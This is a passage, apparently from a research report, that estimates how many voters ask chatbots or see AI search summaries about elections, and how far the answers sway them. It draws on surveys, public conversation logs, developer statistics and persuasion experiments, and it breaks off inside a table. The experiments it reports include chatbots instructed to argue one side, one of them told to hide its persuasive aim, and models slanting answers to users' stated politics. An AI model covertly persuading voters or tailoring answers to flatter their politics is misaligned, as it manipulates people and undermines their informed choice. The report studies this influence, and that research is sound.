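The samples are also a problem because most of these people answered online. Pew chooses its panel members at random and interviewed 236 of them by telephone in October, but only 3% of the people it originally tried to reach answered, after refusals to join the panel and later dropouts. Change Research found its respondents through online advertisements and text messages. Luettgau and colleagues also recruited online, then weighted the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social grade. Weighting helps if the sample has too few 70-year-olds, but the 70-year-olds who answer online surveys probably use chatbots more than other 70-year-olds do, and weighting doesn't correct for that. The surveys that recruit online therefore probably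 overstate use, though nobody has measured by how much.

### AI answers that nobody asked for

Search engines such as Google and Bing now often put a summary written by a language model above the list of links. People read these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot, and many more people see them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults said in August 2026 that they came across them at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%, though Eddy notes that people may just be noticing them more. Fewer people may read them, since 60% told Pew in February that they had ever done so. About one person in ten was unsure in each survey, and people who don't recognise a summary as AI-written can't report having read one.

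It is much less clear how many of these summaries concern elections. In the Change Research poll, 62% of registered voters said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. But in Bernard's quick test before the midterms, Google's search page left out AI answers on elections. The Reuters Institute found that Google turns its summaries off for some breaking-news queries but shows them for background questions about the same events. A voter might therefore get only links when she searches for a candidate's name, but get a summary that is just as relevant to her vote when she searches for the effects of rent control.

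The share of voters who read an AI-written answer relevant to their vote could therefore be close to Pew's 8%, or it could be more than half. This is a much larger uncertainty than anything in the chatbot surveys. A summary probably moves a reader less than a conversation does, because it's short and can't respond to her objections. On the other hand, it may be all she reads. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, reports that people who met an AI summary in March 2025 were less likely to click through to other websites than people who did not. (Some of that difference may be due to the searches themselves, if summaries appear more often for questions that a few sentences can answer.)

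### Who asks, and whether they can be moved

Younger people are more likely to ask chatbots about elections. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 did so, compared with 4% of older adults. In Scotland, a quarter of 25–34-year-olds used AI tools for election information often or very often, while nearly 90% of people over 65 never did. Much of the age gap reflects overall chatbot use, since 57% of Americans under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

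People who ask chatbots about elections are probably more political than average. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for news weekly, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. The share was 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right, compared with 10% overall. These figures are for news, but people who ask about candidates are likely to be similar.

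Many of the voters who expect to ask a chatbot about candidates have already decided how to vote. In the Change Research poll, 17% of those planning to vote Republican for Congress and 15% of those planning to vote Democratic expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 9% of undecided voters. Applying the overall rate of 15% to undecided voters would therefore overestimate how many of them will ask a chatbot. If 100 voters are undecided, the overall rate gives 15 instead of 9, which is about two-thirds too high.

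Committed partisans can still be persuaded in some contests. Mia Taylor and Robert Siebelink, both Democrats, couldn't rely on party loyalty to choose a candidate in a crowded California race. Almost everyone is undecided about a school board candidate they have never heard of. According to the caucusai newsletter, young and non-white voters, who are more likely than others to turn to chatbots, have been among the most persuadable groups in recent elections. But young adults vote less often than older ones, especially in midterms, so some of Pew's 8% will not have voted. An estimate needs the share among people who vote, which might be higher or lower.

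Chatbot users are spread across the parties. In the Change Research poll, 54% of Republicans, 60% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. A chatbot that favoured Democrats would therefore reach many people who already planned to vote for them, as well as many who did not.

Chatbot users are concentrated in a few products, which affects how much any one model's slant matters. In February, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. A slant in ChatGPT's answers could reach about seven times as many people as the same slant in Claude's, if each chatbot's users ask about politics equally often. Nobody has published the share of election questions that each chatbot receives.

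### What users said about their own votes

Luettgau and colleagues also asked British users whether chatbots had influenced them. Among those who had used one for political information, 47% said it had affected their perspective on the issues. Of those who named a direction, 63% said "more liberal" and 37% said "more conservative".

On voting, 60% reported no influence and 40% reported some. This influence appears to have been on turnout rather than choice of party. The paper calls it influence on "voting intentions", but reports that 79% of those influenced felt encouraged to vote and 21% discouraged, which fits a question about whether the chatbot's information had made people more or less likely to vote. If the answers were accurate and applied to all of the 13%, chatbots would have made about 4% of eligible voters more likely to vote and about 1% less likely.

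These answers shouldn't be taken at face value, partly because respondents have no special knowledge of what they would have done without the chatbot. Ellen, the invented voter, might credit the chatbot with her choice even if she had been leaning towards Ortiz for weeks, or deny any influence because she remembers weighing the candidates herself. People who look up politics before an election were also likely to vote anyway, and someone already certain to vote could still report feeling more likely to.

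Even if people report their chatbot use accurately, their answers don't show whether they used a chatbot in place of another source, such as a search engine. In the same researchers' experiments, looking up political issues with a chatbot changed people's beliefs about as much as looking them up with a search engine.

Similar caution applies to the 7% of Scottish respondents who used a chatbot to help them decide. Luxton and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have a significant effect on vote choice in some groups. That is possible, but the 7% doesn't measure how many people changed their vote. It also leaves out anyone who only wanted to check a claim, such as one about the health service, but switched parties because of the answer.

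## What records of real conversations show

Conversation logs, the stored text of what users typed and what the chatbot replied, can show what people asked, how often, and in what words. Unlike surveys, they don't depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced one public collection of logs, gives the example of a user who asked whether it was fair to call Barack Obama a "fraud" for neglecting issues from his 2008 campaign. The log shows that the question was a loaded one about a past president and had little to do with any upcoming vote, whereas a survey would record, at most, that this person asks chatbots about politics.

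### Three public collections

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. For the largest, WildChat, researchers ran a public chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and required users to agree that their conversations might be released. LMSYS-Chat comes from a site where visitors could try and compare different companies' models without paying or registering. ShareChat consists of conversations that users had made public by creating a link to them. About 72% of these are with ChatGPT and under 1% with Claude (*ShareChat*, 2025).

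None of the three is a random sample of chatbot users. A voter who wants help with her ballot may avoid a site that could publish what she types. People who share a conversation usually think it will interest somebody, so political arguments are probably more likely to be shared than requests for recipes.

Zu defines "political" broadly. A message counts if it concerns real public power or the business of government, including elections, parties, courts, taxes, immigration and war. The definition also covers practical dealings with the state, such as drafting a complaint to an agency, but excludes fictional politics and office politics. Messages that counted included a question about transferring social insurance between areas and a request for song lyrics about Native Americans during the European conquest. A whole conversation counts as political if the user sends even one political message.

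GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, first discarded messages with no plausible political content. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then separately classified the remaining messages under the same instructions, labeling each as political or not and assigning it one of twelve topics and one of eight purposes. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, with Claude's as a check. Neither model was given the chatbots' replies, so the study measures what people asked for but not the political slant of the answers they received.

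### How well the sorting worked

Zu compared GPT's labels with those of human coders on 3,000 messages. GPT called 1,543 messages political, and the coders agreed on 1,188 of them, so its precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) was 0.77. The coders called 1,287 messages political in total, including those 1,188, so GPT's recall (the share of political messages that it caught) was 0.92. Judged by the coders' labels, GPT wrongly included 355 messages and missed 99.

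That may not hold for the full collections, because the 3,000 messages deliberately over-represent political and doubtful cases. The human coders called 43% of them political, compared with a few percent of messages in the collections. The test set also included 810 messages that the first model had discarded, and the coders judged only about nine of those, or roughly 1%, to be political. But discarded messages probably make up more than nine-tenths of the collections, so if 1% of all discarded messages were political, the sorting would have missed roughly one political message for every three it counted. The missed messages could then outnumber the wrongly included ones, and the true political share could be slightly higher than the reported one.

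| Collection | Period | Conversations | Political | Political conversations in which the user takes a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | April to August 2023 | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

ShareChat's political share is nearly six times WildChat's, roughly as expected if people prefer to share political conversations. The other two collections are better for estimating everyday use. The share also varies by place, and within WildChat it was 2.3% in North America and 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa.

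The share of conversations classified as political depends on the method, even for similar users. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another classification of WildChat, limited to 42,300 conversations from the United States. A newer OpenAI model, instructed to ignore passing mentions, labelled 3.5% of them political, which is about 50% higher than Zu's figure for North America.

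### What people wanted from the chatbot

Zu classified 248,935 political messages by purpose and found that 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% wanted help with writing, and 11.8% wanted the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Another 9.4% expressed opinions or arguments. One user, for example, argued that it was hard to call JD Vance far-right because his statements were mostly conservative. Human coders and GPT agreed on the exact purpose only 64% of the time, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough, but such errors could not easily explain why information-seeking leads by so much.

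These figures are relevant to the tests of slant described earlier, in which models changed their answers when users identified their politics. In WildChat, users stated a position of their own in only about one political conversation in twelve. The anonymous questions that researchers put to models may therefore resemble ordinary use more than one might fear. (A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could still know which side a user is on.)

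Political conversations also tend to be longer. In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with one user message were political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Some of this difference arises because a long conversation has more chances to include a political message. But it is also consistent with people using chatbots to work through political questions as well as to look up facts.

### After the 2024 result

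WildChat records the time of each conversation and usually the country, so Zu could study the days around the 2024 US presidential election. The Associated Press called the race for Donald Trump on November 6. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the call, assuming that any trends would otherwise have continued smoothly.

The share of American users' political conversations in which they stated a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Neither measure clearly changed outside the United States. The rise in stated positions was just as large in political conversations that weren't about the election. When Zu moved the cutoff six hours earlier, most of the effect remained, which suggests that the change had begun as results came in on election night.

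It is less clear whether Americans also talked about politics more. In the four weeks either side of the call, the political share of all US conversations rose by 3.7 percentage points according to GPT's labels, but by only 0.24 points according to Claude's. The rise in stated positions was about the same with either model's labels, at 8.5 and 9.2 points.

Voting was over by then, so these conversations can't have changed the result, but they show that a single event can alter how people use chatbots within days. An average over more than two years is therefore a poor guide to chatbot use in the last week of a campaign, when conversations are most likely to affect a vote.

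### From conversations to people

Only a small part of the political material concerns elections. In WildChat, elections and voting were the main topic of 4.8% of political conversations, and political conversations were 3.3% of the total:

$$0.048 \times 0.033 \approx 0.0016$$

That is roughly 5,000 of the 3.18 million conversations, or about 0.16%. The 4.8% may be too high, because Zu's breakdown of the same collection by type of country shows shares of 2.0% to 3.6% across the groups. Using those shares would lower the result to between 0.07% and 0.12%.

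On the other hand, each conversation is counted under only one main topic. A voter's question about a senator's record may go under "parties and politicians", and a question about the effects of rent control may go under "policy", though either answer could affect her vote. The share of conversations that bear on someone's vote is therefore between 0.16% and 3.3%, and probably much closer to 0.16%, since many of the rest involve paperwork, foreign affairs or homework.

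Election questions can make up a tiny share of conversations and still come from many voters, because people use chatbots for many other things. If every user of a chatbot had 100 conversations in October and asked about the election in exactly one, only 1% of conversations would be about the election.

Converting one kind of share into the other requires two more numbers:

$$\text{share of users who asked} = \frac{s \times c}{k}$$

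Here $s$ is the share of conversations about elections, $c$ is the average number of conversations per user over the period, and $k$ is the average number of election conversations among users who had at least one.

ChatGPT's traffic gives a rough estimate of $c$. By July 2025, about 700 million people used it each week and sent about 18 billion messages, or 26 per person. If a typical conversation contains four messages from the user (an assumption), each person would have about 26 conversations in four weeks. A thousand users would have about 26,000, and at WildChat's rate of 0.16%, about 42 would concern elections.

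Those 42 conversations could come from 42 people who asked once each, which would mean about 4% of users asked about an election, or from seven people who asked six times each, which would mean 0.7% did. Scaled up to 700 million users, those shares are about 29 million and 5 million people. Zu counted conversations and did not estimate $k$, so we can't tell from the logs alone which figure is closer. People who follow politics closely probably return to the subject often, which would make the lower figure more plausible, but someone who asks only about a school board race may ask just once.

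### What the logs leave out

Even an accurate count of the people in a log doesn't show how many of them can vote. WildChat includes the approximate country of most conversations, based on the user's internet address, but not the user's age or citizenship. A Canadian student writing an essay on the Electoral College and an Ohio voter comparing Senate candidates could both be counted under "elections". Nearly half of WildChat's conversations are not in English, and many of its users had no national election in the month they wrote.

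A log also ends when the user stops typing. If someone reads a comparison of two candidates and closes the window, the log is the same whether they believed all of it or none of it. Users occasionally write that an answer convinced them, but most have no reason to. Logs don't record votes either, and Zu does not claim that the chatbots' replies persuaded anyone.

### What developers have published

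Developers can sample from all their users, which corrects one weakness of the public collections. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's data in *How People Use ChatGPT*, automatically classifying a representative sample of conversations without anyone reading the messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. It reports that 49% of messages asked for an explanation or advice, 40% asked for a task to be done, and 11% expressed something, such as a personal reflection.

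This resembles Zu's finding that people rarely use chatbots to air political opinions, though OpenAI's "expressing" category also includes play. The study is of limited use for elections because OpenAI gave no separate figure for politics. A question about a candidate's tax plan would presumably count as "seeking information", along with questions about train times and dinosaurs.

No developer appears to have published a count of election-related conversations for 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page, covers messages up to September 2026 but reports only broad topics. In its statement for the 2026 elections, OpenAI says people ask ChatGPT how to register and where to vote, but it gives no numbers.

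Google has published more detail, but its categories mix voting with other government business. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classified 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products from April 6 to 19, 2026. The share of AI use outside work that went to government services and civic obligations was almost 20 times the share of people's time spent on them. Search Engine Journal notes that this category covers licences, taxes and fines as well as voting. Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* assigns 26% of government and civic use to "civic obligations & participation", which still covers much more than elections. ATLAS leaves out the AI summaries above Google's search results, which reach over 2.5 billion people. The Gemini app alone passed one billion monthly users in August 2026, so even if only a very small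 share of use concerned elections, it could involve millions of people.

The closest thing to a 2026 figure comes from Anthropic, which releases the share of Claude conversations on each of nearly 1,200 topics by month and US state. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an August 2026 analysis of this data, found that "politics and public record" made up about 0.5% of US conversations in April and May. It ranked 66th of 189 broader topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, more than 20% produced an analysis or summary, and only 3% produced advice or a recommendation.

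In the Pew survey, 40% of people using chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to decide. The 3% may be so much lower because it is a share of conversations rather than people, and most of those conversations may have had nothing to do with choosing a candidate. Claude may also have declined to advise, as it first did with Mia Taylor. And because each conversation was labelled by its main output, one that described six races at length and recommended a candidate in the last line could count as an explanation.

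The same analysis compared states with primaries at different times to estimate how much an election increases political conversation. In eight states with primaries in May, the political share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Relative to the later states, the rise was about 20%. Only two of 210 topics grew more in the May states, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The true effect is probably larger, because Google searches about the primaries were already up in those states in April. Based on the increase in Oregon, where turnout was unusually high, the analysis projected that politics would reach about 0.7% of US conversations around the November midterms. Anthropic does not seem to have released the actual figure by early December.

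Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of all use of the company's products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US presidential election. About two-thirds of the election conversations asked for analysis or explanation. The 2024 figure covers only elections, while the 2026 figure covers politics in general, so comparing them can't show whether election use has grown.

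These small shares are compatible with the larger numbers from surveys. Pew's 8% of US adults is about 16% of the adults who use chatbots. If each person in that 16% had one election conversation in four weeks, and the average user had 26 conversations in total (a rough guess), elections would make up about 0.6% of all conversations. With two election conversations each, the share would be about 1.2%. Both figures are close to what Anthropic reported before the 2024 election, although Claude's users may be more interested in politics than ChatGPT's.

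## How far voters trust and act on chatbot answers

Surveys differ widely on how far people trust chatbots on politics. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of people overall. In Scotland, Luxton and colleagues found that 13% of respondents considered AI political information very or completely accurate, while 40% agreed that it was biased. But when Luettgau and colleagues asked British users about the political information chatbots had given them around the 2024 election, 87% rated it accurate.

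All of these figures measure stated trust, whereas an estimate of influence needs reliance, which no survey of voters has measured well.

### Why the trust figures differ

The Scottish 13% and the British 87% describe different people and use different thresholds. Most of the Scottish respondents had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, so they were judging AI political information largely by reputation. The British figure covers only people who had asked a chatbot about politics and had an opinion about the replies. It also evidently counts those who answered "fairly accurate", whereas the Scottish figure includes only the most favourable answers.

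Among the British users, 38% thought the replies leaned left or right, close to the 40% in Scotland. A user can think, without contradiction, that a chatbot's facts are correct but chosen to suit one side.

In Scotland, suspicion of bias was highest among people aged 16–24 (48%) and 25–34 (47%), the groups that use chatbots most for election information. Luxton and colleagues suggest that familiarity may bring a clearer understanding of the tools' limitations. That is plausible, but the figures cover whole age groups, and most people in these groups don't often use chatbots for this purpose. The young people who suspect bias may be the ones who avoid using chatbots for election information.

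The three Reuters figures are consistent only if about one respondent in nine counts as a user, since (20 − 17) / (44 − 17) ≈ 0.11. That is close to the share who get news from chatbots each week, so the 44% probably describes those people and not everyone who has ever used ChatGPT. The figures also imply that about 24% of people who trust chatbots for news use them for it, compared with about 8% of those who don't trust them.

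This gap doesn't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust, and probably both happen. People who expect good answers are more likely to try a chatbot, and they come to trust it if the answers are good. Those who get bad answers may stop using it, so the remaining users are more satisfied. Any forecast depends on which effect is stronger. If using chatbots builds trust, trust will rise as more voters use them. If trust mainly determines who uses them, the next users will be more sceptical than the present ones.

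An estimate of influence needs to measure trust among the people who ask chatbots questions. The overall figure of 20% is too low for this because it mostly reflects people who will never see a chatbot's answer.

Trust in chatbots generally can also differ from trust in one answer. A voter may think AI makes too many mistakes and still believe ChatGPT when it lists three candidates' positions on rent control with links. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable, so these users give the chatbot's judgment of the press some weight. Many also seem to accept answers without checking them. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news but only 4% often or always clicked through to the original source, so more than half of the users did not click through often.

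### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Researchers who study how people use machines treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) applies this distinction to chatbot logs.

People can rely on something they say they distrust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The study explains that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance also depends on how easy the source is to approach. A voter who doubts ChatGPT could likewise use it because it is easy to approach, especially if the alternative is phoning a county official.

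People can also rate a chatbot as more trustworthy than a human without acting differently on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided on a charitable donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three groups. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was about £37 for AI advisers and £36 for human advisers. That could explain why the two kinds of advice had similar results, but not why neither differed from no advice. The ratings also call for some caution, because only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human.

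Stated trust still has some predictive value. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking to it. The predictive value may depend on which kind of trust researchers ask about. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI, and proposes using the trust people report right after working with the AI on a decision.

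### Weight of advice

The standard measure of reliance comes from experiments in which people estimate a number, receive advice and then estimate again:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgement} - \text{first judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}}$$

Suppose Ellen, the invented voter, guesses that Ortiz's bus plan would cost $10 million a year. A chatbot puts the cost at $30 million, and she settles on $16 million. She has moved $6 million across the $20 million gap between her guess and the chatbot's figure, so the weight of the advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the chatbot and 1 if she adopted its figure. It would be −0.1 if she suspected the chatbot of opposing Ortiz and lowered her estimate to $8 million.

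Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 48% of the way towards advice from a source that seemed good, 37% towards advice from a neutral source and 32% towards advice from a source that seemed poor. What people think of an adviser therefore matters, but a poor reputation removed only a third of the reliance that a good one produced. If chatbots are similar, many voters who call them inaccurate will still be moved by their answers. (These experiments mostly concerned estimates such as the distance between two cities, where people have no party to defend.)

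The same average weight on advice can reflect very different behaviour. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, the same as someone who always moves three-tenths of the way towards it. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display with a machine's help, and the most common approach was to compromise between their own estimate and the machine's.

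A voter choosing between parties can't move partway toward a chatbot's answer. A vote can't be split, and the formula needs a number, but there is none halfway between the Greens and the Conservatives. Rating each party from 0 to 100 would allow partial shifts, but a change in ratings might not change the vote.

The formula also fails when the advice matches the voter's first judgement, because it then divides by zero, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes in a study of pathologists. When the advice is only close to the first judgement, the result is unstable, a problem *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also raises. If Ellen first rates Ortiz at 69, the chatbot's advice amounts to a rating of 70 and she ends at 72, the weight is 3, although her rating has barely changed. Both problems would be common in politics, where chatbots often recommend the party the user already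 supports.

For choices between fixed options, researchers count switches instead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", or how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* uses a "switch rate" that counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Suppose 100 voters ask a chatbot which party suits them, and it names the party that 60 of them already preferred. If four of the other 40 switch to its choice, the switch rate is 10%, but only 4% of all the voters have changed their minds. An observer who compared advice with votes would find 64% agreement and might greatly overestimate the chatbot's influence.

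A switch rate also misses undecided voters, who have no first answer to switch from, and voters whom an answer drives to a party it did not recommend. It can't be applied to the many chatbot answers that compare the parties without choosing one, because they give voters nothing to agree or disagree with. Some voters would have changed their minds anyway, so measuring the chatbot's effect requires a control group.

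### Chatbots that seem to favour the other side

Experiments only partly support the idea that voters ignore chatbots they see as biased against their side. If voters did ignore them, a slanted chatbot could do little more than reassure people who already agreed with its answers.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one and then rated the headline again. One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and was told to convey left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Participants used each chatbot for four headlines in the first experiment and chose one chatbot in the second.

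Trust in a headline rose by about one point when a chatbot correctly called it true and fell by about 0.8 points when a chatbot correctly called it false. When the chatbot was wrong, trust fell by about one point for true headlines and rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points for false ones. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but people reconsidering on their own is unlikely to explain why ratings moved toward the chatbot's verdict in both directions.

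Political distance between the participant and the chatbot made little difference. It mattered only in the first experiment, where trust in true headlines that were politically distant from the participant rose less if the chatbot also seemed distant. Participants accepted corrections of false headlines about equally whether the chatbot seemed politically close or distant.

This may overstate how readily voters would take political advice from a chatbot that leans the other way. Both chatbots had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes or Reuters where possible, so a conservative could accept the left-leaning chatbot's verdict because of its sources, but a recommendation to vote for a party has no such check. When participants could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If voters choose chatbots this way, fewer of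 them will get answers from the other side.

An older experiment used a task closer to a political decision. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city budget after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants weren't told which version they had. On average, Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and they appeared to change their budgets as much as those who didn't. But only about 100 people noticed, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the experiment can't show that noticing a slant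 makes no difference.

A fairer test is to assign the perception of bias at random, as *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) did with 2,144 Americans. Each held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Beforehand, a quarter of participants read that AI systems may have biases that developers try to correct. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The third group read the same text plus facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The control group saw only a waiting screen.

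The control group's agreement with its mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the strongest warning and 0.93 with the shorter partisan warning, so the warnings reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% and 23%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect. The researchers also counted people who gave up the belief completely, an all-or-nothing measure that resembles a vote more than an average rating does. The strongest warning had a larger effect on this measure, with 22.1% giving up the belief compared with 34.4% of the control group, a reduction of over a third.

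People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but most of the chatbot's effect remained. Thinking that a chatbot opposes their side therefore seems to make people rely on it less without ending their reliance. This perception probably mattered more here than in the headline study because the warning said the chatbot was biased against the participant's own side, and because participants had an argument to resist instead of a fact to check. Existing opinions about AI could reduce reliance in the same way outside the laboratory. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

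### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings that a chatbot may be trying to persuade the user work better than warnings about bias in general. Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a warning that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 46%. In the second experiment, also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

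Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label like the one European law now encourages. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot about a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

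| Study | What participants read before the conversation | Change in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased, with no direction given | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's training favours the other party | −23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus its chief executive's political ties | −28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt chatbots to persuade, and answers may be one-sided | −46% |
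| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | "AI-generated" label | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The label plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade | About −50% |

The percentages come from studies with different topics, models and scales, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the two warnings that had no detectable effect gave people no reason to suspect a motive behind the chatbot's answers, while the others suggested a motive or a political opponent.

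These results apply most directly to campaign chatbots, because an ordinary assistant usually has no hidden instructions to persuade that a warning could disclose. A warning could also make voters discount accurate answers. In the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful, so the partisan warnings weakened corrections as well as persuasion. It is also unclear how long a warning works, since all three studies tested one conversation shortly after the warning. A voter who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it.

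The warnings reduced reliance much more than they reduced stated trust. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance, while the chatbot's effect fell by nearly half. A survey measuring only trust in AI would have missed almost all of this change.

### Trust questions for an estimate

To be useful for an estimate, a survey would have to ask people who had consulted a chatbot about the election how far they trusted a particular answer. Luettgau and colleagues came close, asking how accurate the replies had seemed and whether they had favoured left-wing or right-wing views. A new survey would also need to record each person's party, because a left-wing slant may put off a Conservative voter and reassure a Labour one. It should ask whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade them, since that belief made a large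 difference in the experiments.

Measuring reliance requires separate questions. The survey would have to ask which party or candidate the person preferred before consulting the chatbot, with "undecided" as an option, and which they preferred afterwards. It would also have to ask which party or candidate the chatbot's answer seemed to favour, if any, and whether the person checked that answer elsewhere. Luettgau and colleagues did ask whether the replies had changed how likely people were to vote for particular politicians or parties, but the printed answer options mention only the right. Someone whom a chatbot had persuaded to support Labour had no clear way to report it. People may also misremember their earlier preference, so it would be better to interview them before and after they consult the chatbot.

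The size of the effect has to come from an experiment that includes the same trust question, so that researchers can measure it separately for people who trust chatbots more and less. The average effect among voters who ask is then

$$\bar{e} = \sum_g p_g\, e_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of those voters at trust level $g$ and $e_g$ is the effect the experiment found at that level. Suppose an answer moves people with high trust by 4 points and everyone else by 1 point. If 44% of the voters who ask have high trust, the average effect is about 2.3 points. If researchers mistakenly used the 20% for the whole population, they would get 1.6 points, almost a third too low.

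DiGiuseppe and Robison have already used a suitable question in an experiment, asking how much people trusted chatbots "to give you reliable information on topics you care about". They found no evidence that trust altered the effect of the partisan warnings. The same data could also show whether people with more trust changed their economic beliefs more, but not whether they changed their votes.

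## How far chatbots told to persuade move opinions

In December 2025, Nature and Science each published a large set of experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. In both, researchers told a chatbot which side to argue for and measured people's opinions before and after they talked to it. The results mainly show how far a conversation changes an opinion, which is one step in how chatbots could influence votes.

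### Three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants came from two websites that recruit people for online studies. They rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day. A random half then named the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half named the personal quality that mattered most. Participants also explained their choice in writing.

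They then exchanged three rounds of messages, over about eight minutes, with a chatbot assigned, again at random, to argue for Harris or Trump. The chatbot was given their earlier answers, could search the web, and was told to be respectful and fact-based. Afterwards, they answered the main questions again.

People who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one. Nobody in the experiment had a neutral conversation, so this gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. One chatbot alone therefore moved the average participant about half as much, roughly 1.5 points. The gap was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and just under 2 in conversations about a personal quality.

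The Canadian study had 1,530 participants and the Polish one had 2,118, all of whom discussed a policy issue. Some chatbots in these studies had unusual instructions, such as to avoid facts, so the table covers only people who talked to the standard version.

| Election | Participants compared | Gap in ratings (points out of 100) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
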